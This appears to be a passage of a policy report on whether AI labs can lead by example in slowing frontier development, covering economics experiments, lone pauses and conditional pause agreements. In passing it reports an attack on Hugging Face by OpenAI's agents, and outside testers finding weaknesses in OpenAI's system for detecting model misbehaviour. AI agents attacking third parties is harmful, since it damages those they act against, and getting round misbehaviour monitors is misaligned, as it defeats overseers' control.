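Restraint can also set a standard that others come under pressure to meet. Even rivals that don't believe in the danger may follow if falling short would lose them customers, recruits or political goodwill. That requires outsiders who can compare the companies and care about the difference. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the top". He says Anthropic aimed to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies would compete on safety. This should work best for practices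 that rivals can adopt without falling far behind, such as a testing procedure, and less well for a six-week delay, which would set back any rival that copied it by the full six weeks.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed another route, which he called graduated reciprocation, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small step, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond in kind. If the other side does, the next step can be larger. If it doesn't, the first side has lost little and can still defend itself. The strategy requires an opponent that can see the step, believes it is sincere and also wants to reduce the tension. The American and Soviet withdrawals of 1991 roughly fit this pattern.

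### Experiments on leading by example

To study whether people follow an example, economists have them play a game for money. In a common version, each of four players receives some tokens every round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so whoever puts it in loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. Putting tokens in corresponds to holding back, because the individual loses and the group gains.

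Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, compared groups whose members all contributed to a shared pool at the same time with groups in which a leader contributed first. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021), in *Leading-by-Example*, list the results for 14 groups of each kind, which played 16 rounds with 25 tokens a round. Players contributed 40% of their tokens without a leader and 52% with one. Leaders contributed 61% and their followers about 50%. Contributions rose further when the leader could exclude group members. But when groups had to appoint a leader themselves, only a minority succeeded.

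Gächter and Renner (2014) found no such gain in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, an early version of a study they published in 2018. They compared 12 groups with a leader and 12 without over ten rounds. Average contributions were 9.6 out of 20 tokens a round with a leader and 10.2 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Followers gave about 1.6 tokens less than their leader, and leaders gradually reduced their contributions.

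Gächter and Renner also asked players what they expected others to contribute. In the first round, the leader's contribution strongly influenced followers' expectations. In later rounds, the other followers' previous contributions had more influence. An extra token from the leader raised followers' expectations by 0.37 tokens, while an extra token from the other followers in the previous round raised them by 0.52. A leader who starts low, or whose followers have begun to hold back tokens, therefore has trouble raising the group's contributions.

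Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled 14 such experiments, ten from Germany. Eleven of the experiments, with 369 groups, allowed a comparison between groups with and without a leader. Having a leader raised contributions by about 11 percentage points after adjustment for differences between the experiments. The average follower gave about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token the leader gave.

With three followers, that adds up to 2.1 tokens, which would be a displacement rate of −210%. The true effect is probably weaker, because leaders also respond to their followers, and part of the 0.7 may reflect that. If the full 0.7 were due to the leader, the leader in the four-player game would gain a net 0.24 tokens for each one it put in, and would break even if each follower matched half of its contribution. Each follower would gain 0.54, so following would be better than leading.

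Contributions declined over the rounds with or without a leader. They declined more slowly with a leader, but that difference disappears when one of the experiments is excluded. Followers also matched their leader less closely in larger groups.

*The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003) tested restraint more directly than the usual game, in which people contribute to something good. Its players could make an investment that harmed everyone, and followers invested 15% less in it when a leader set a good example. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, though, leaders kept about 85% of their money out of the harmful investment, while followers kept out only about 25%.

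Sturm and Weimann tested Hoel's emissions model directly. They taught economics students the selfish strategy and the best joint outcome, then had them play ten rounds in groups of five. In ten of the 12 groups with a leader, the leader cut emissions to near the level that was best for everyone. Followers cooperated until at least the second-to-last round in three of those ten groups, but in the other seven, most followers took advantage of the leader.

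Hoel's model predicts that each follower cuts 0.1 units less for every extra unit the leader cuts. Among the students, however, each follower cut on average about 0.6 to 0.75 units more in groups whose leader cut one unit more. The three successful groups contributed a good deal to this average. There were too few groups to show that having a leader raised total cuts, and leaders earned no more than they would have without leading.

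The players in these experiments were students with a few euros at stake, and nobody could overtake the leader for good. A lab that ignores a rival's restraint may gain a lasting advantage, so it has less reason to follow the rival's example than the students did. But labs can talk to one another, and they face outside pressure that anonymous students don't.

### Whether a lone pause would alarm anyone

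Some people who want Anthropic to pause alone think others couldn't ignore it. In one proposal, the company stops work on more capable models for three months, moves all its staff to safety work, lets outsiders check that it has done so, and asks other labs to join. Supporters expect this to put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have suggested they would stop if others did. They doubt slower rivals could catch up in three months.

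Supporters also note that after Anthropic withheld Mythos, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. Mythos's hacking abilities might have prompted that call anyway, though withholding Mythos probably drew more attention to them.

Sceptics reply that a company can raise such an alarm only once. If nobody joins, the paused lab's products fall behind, it earns less, and it can no longer afford the chips for its safety research. Its views may also count for less with governments and other labs. If the lab doesn't publish evidence of a specific danger, people will look for other motives for the pause. Evidence that rivals could check against their own models would be more persuasive, but it might also help them build more capable models.

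A longer pause costs a lab more money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the six-week delay, according to UA.News. That was ample money for a short delay, but an indefinite pause would be much harder to finance because the company would have no new models to sell.

Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that when lab leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected any major one because the United States might lose its lead over China. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI until March, said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow their own work if their unreleased models were really dangerous. The investor Michael Burry called the appeals self-serving, since a general slowdown protects the companies already in front. A call for restraint is less convincing when it may benefit the lab making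 it, and a lab that only asks for limits on everyone gives up less than one that also stops by itself.

The United States could also pause first to show China that it is serious. Chinese officials who hear American warnings while Washington restricts chip exports may suspect that the warnings are an excuse to hold China back. A pause that hurt American companies would be harder to explain that way. Before joining, China would still have to be able to verify the pause and believe that its own models pose a similar danger. If its leaders mainly want to catch up, an American pause gives them time to do so.

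### What rivals adopted after September

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to only one measure regardless of what others did, which was to embed the outside evaluators described earlier. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Amodei wrote that limiting the pace of progress would require coordination between companies and support from governments.

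OpenAI's Sam Altman responded the same day, calling the evaluators "a great idea" and promising that OpenAI would do the same (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*). Other leaders supported the essay more generally. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reposted an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry body that would test models. IBTimes Australia counts all four companies as accepting the evaluators, but only Altman clearly copied the commitment.

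METR reports that OpenAI let one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend three weeks testing the company's internal system for detecting misbehaviour by its models. They found several new weaknesses. This access was useful, but much less than a permanent team with an employee's permissions would have.

OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, before Amodei's essay, so the essay can't have caused it. The pause covered reinforcement learning on models OpenAI meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. If either company followed the other, it was Anthropic, which delayed its own training in November.

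More likely, both were responding to the same event, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. Shared evidence of danger can make several labs more careful at once, and the displacement rate would then look negative even though no lab's restraint had influenced another's.

After the essay, Altman explained that "pacing" didn't mean stopping. He expected progress to stay rapid, though slower than it would otherwise be, because safety checks and monitoring are expensive. He also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, which may ease pressure from investors but isn't a slowdown in itself.

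AI companies kept launching products. Anthropic released a new small model on 7 October, OpenAI began introducing a GPT-6 version of ChatGPT the same day, and Google announced an AI agent for offices a day later. The companies had developed these products earlier, so the launches are weak evidence of the pace of training that autumn. In its public reply to Anthropic's six-week delay in November, OpenAI didn't announce a delay of its own.

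The clearest case of imitation involves outside evaluators, who take up little of a lab's time. There is no comparable evidence that a rival gave up training time because Anthropic had. This is roughly the result to expect from a race to the top when the most valuable form of restraint is also the hardest to copy. Amodei no longer relies on example alone. UA.News reports that he wrote in November that only a law could ensure that all companies comply.

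### Promises to slow down if others do

A lab can avoid displacement by promising to slow down on the condition that its rivals do too. If the condition covers every capable lab, nobody is left to take over the work. The lab also keeps something to offer in negotiations, unlike the country in Hoel's model, which has already cut its emissions.

But everyone can make such a promise without anyone slowing down. If three labs each promise to slow down once the other two have, all three can keep their word forever while going at full speed. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, OpenAI's Leo Gao describes the same deadlock, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

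The labs could solve this by making each promise depend on the others' signatures instead of their actions. Each might agree to stop large training runs for six weeks from 1 March if the other two sign the same agreement by 1 February. A lab that signs doesn't have to stop if either of the others refuses, and if all three sign, they stop on the same day. However, any one lab can veto the agreement by not signing. An agreement that needed only two signatures would be easier to reach, but the third lab could then expand, as the outsider did in Cournot's model.

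Even a company that would accept such terms may hesitate to say so first, because it fears alarming its investors or looking weak. One suggestion is a private channel where chief executives can register that they are open to a pause. The channel would put them in touch only if at least two had registered.

The employees' letter may help in a more public way. Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, co-founders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it, as Mowshowitz notes. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Each lab now knows that people at its rivals share the concern, and that its rivals know the same about its own staff. But the letter asks the US government to support the development of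 tools for pacing AI, and doesn't commit any company to using them.

Developers could also all pause when one lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Lawfare describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which that lab stops work on the model and the other developers are told. They then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The lab that finds a problem falls less far behind this way, so it has less reason to hide the result. But the others have to trust the test, because a lab that was already behind would gain from making everyone pause.

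Such arrangements carry more legal risk than one lab's restraint. American antitrust law targets agreements between competitors, so a lab that decides on its own to pause is fairly safe, but rivals that commit to pausing together may not be. According to Lawfare's analysis, the risk depends on how firm the commitment is. A looser promise is legally safer but gives rivals less reason to rely on it.

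In June 2026, around the time Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did, OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A government could bind all the labs under its authority at once, so none would have to slow down first.

Whether the promise comes from a contract or a law, each lab has to know that the others are keeping it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. If OpenAI and other rivals gave evaluators the access he describes, a lab could promise to match its competitors' pace and find out whether they had slowed down.
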